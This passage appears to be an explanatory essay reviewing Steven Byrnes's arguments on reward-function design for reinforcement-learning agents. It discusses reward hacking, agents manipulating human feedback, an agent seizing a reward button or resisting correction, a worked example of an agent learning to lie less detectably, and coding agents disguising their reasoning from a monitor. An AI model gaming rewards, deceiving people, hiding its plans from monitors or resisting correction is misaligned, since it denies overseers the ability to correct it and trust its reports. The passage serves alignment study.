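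Part of the disagreement depends on what the agent plans to maximise, which Silver and Sutton leave open. If the agent plans only with the current reward network and ignores future updates, it has no incentive to manipulate the feedback that adjusts the network, though it can still game the measurements. But in a footnote, they say that human feedback can also be seen as the agent's overall objective. An agent that plans to maximise this feedback has a reason to manipulate people, and Byrnes's argument about feedback is strongest against this version of the proposal.

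The snake-pit argument depends on the claim that every available reward would be harmful, which Byrnes supports with examples instead of a proof. Some combinations may be adequate for a weak agent. The dispute is then about whether people will find a safe reward before agents can resist correction, and neither side has experiments that settle it.

#### Would reward hacking stop progress first?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that reward hacking may hold back capable agents before they become dangerous. If agents learn to write papers that look good but don't work, developers will have to solve the problem to make agents useful. The solutions might also help align the agents.

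Byrnes replies that developers could use a simple reward button. For example, a person tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money has arrived and a waiting period has passed. The agent can't earn the reward with a plan that merely sounds good. The agent could therefore become very useful, and the method would keep working until the agent was able to seize the button. Byrnes thinks this wouldn't work for safety research, because wrong arguments about safety can persuade people, and there is no clear result to check, as there is with a bank balance.

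The commenter objects that an agent that can earn so much could probably also seize the button. If it earned the money lawfully and left the button alone, developers would already have solved much of the alignment or security problem. The commenter also thinks that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people could safely use AI for more of the research. Another commenter expects patches to work in every case developers test, then fail at some higher level of ability. On that view, the most dangerous outcome is that AI becomes able to automate AI research before it can reliably automate safety research.

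### Writing the reward as code

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes proposes a research field devoted to reward functions, observing that reinforcement learning textbooks explain at length how to maximise a reward but say little about what it should be. A small change to the reward can have a large effect. For example, a board-game program that earns +1 for winning and −1 for losing gets better at winning, but if the signs are swapped, it gets better at losing.

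Byrnes asks designers to write down the actual program, because a description in words can hide the difficulty. "Penalise lying" sounds better than "penalise getting caught lying", but a program can penalise only the lies that it detects. Suppose a lie gains an agent 10 points, the penalty is 30 and the program detects 20% of lies. The average gain is

10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4

so lying pays. Doubling the penalty makes this −2, but if the agent finds a type of lie that the program detects only 5% of the time, the gain rises to 7. The agent has then learned to lie less detectably instead of telling the truth.

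One could reply that modern rewards needn't consist entirely of code. A commenter on Byrnes's proposal points out that language-model developers already write principles in ordinary words and have another model apply them. Byrnes answers a similar objection in an earlier essay. He grants that code can include a second learning system, but argues that someone still has to choose its data and training objective, and that the agent can exploit that system's errors. The experiments with rubrics support this for present models, but a better judge reduced the damage, so written principles may still be a useful part of the solution.

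Byrnes recommends studying the human brain, whose innate rewards sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms. Byrnes suspects that these rewards depend on what a person is thinking as well as what they do. A similar reward function for an AI would have to read the agent's internal plans. It could in principle penalise an intention to deceive even if nobody would catch the lie. But training might teach the agent to disguise its plans, as the coding agents did when a monitor's verdict on their reasoning became part of their reward. Byrnes has no finished design and accepts that a safe reward function of this kind may not exist.
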